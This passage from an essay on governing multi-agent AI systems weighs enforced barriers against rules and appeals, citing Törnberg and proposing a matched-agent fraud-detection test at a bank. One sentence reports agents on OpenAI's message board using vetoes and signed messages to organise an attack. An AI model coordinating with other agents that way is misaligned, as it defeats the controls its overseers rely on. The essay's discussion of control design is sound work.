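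The case for hard separation is that rules work only on agents that respond to them. Törnberg notes that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which weakens the reputations and lasting relationships that many human institutions rely on. Vetoes and signed messages helped the agents on OpenAI's message board organise an attack. An enforced limit on network access doesn't depend on what the agents agree among themselves, although it can have gaps.

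Each approach also depends on the other. Independent review requires a barrier that keeps reviewers from reading one another's answers early, and a gateway requires someone with the authority to write its rules, hear complaints and approve exceptions. The bank should rely first on enforced barriers for actions it can't undo, such as exporting customer records. Rules and appeals are better suited to disputed judgments, such as whether a pattern indicates fraud.

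Törnberg doesn't assume that institutions built for people will work for agents, and proposes testing matched populations under different rules. *MoltJournal* is a first illustration. This journal for research agents puts five of the seven principles into practice. The bank could run a smaller test on past fraud cases. Two identical sets of agents would work behind the same barriers, but only one set would have a procedure for challenging and withdrawing patterns. The bank could then compare how many frauds each set missed and how many honest payments each set stopped.
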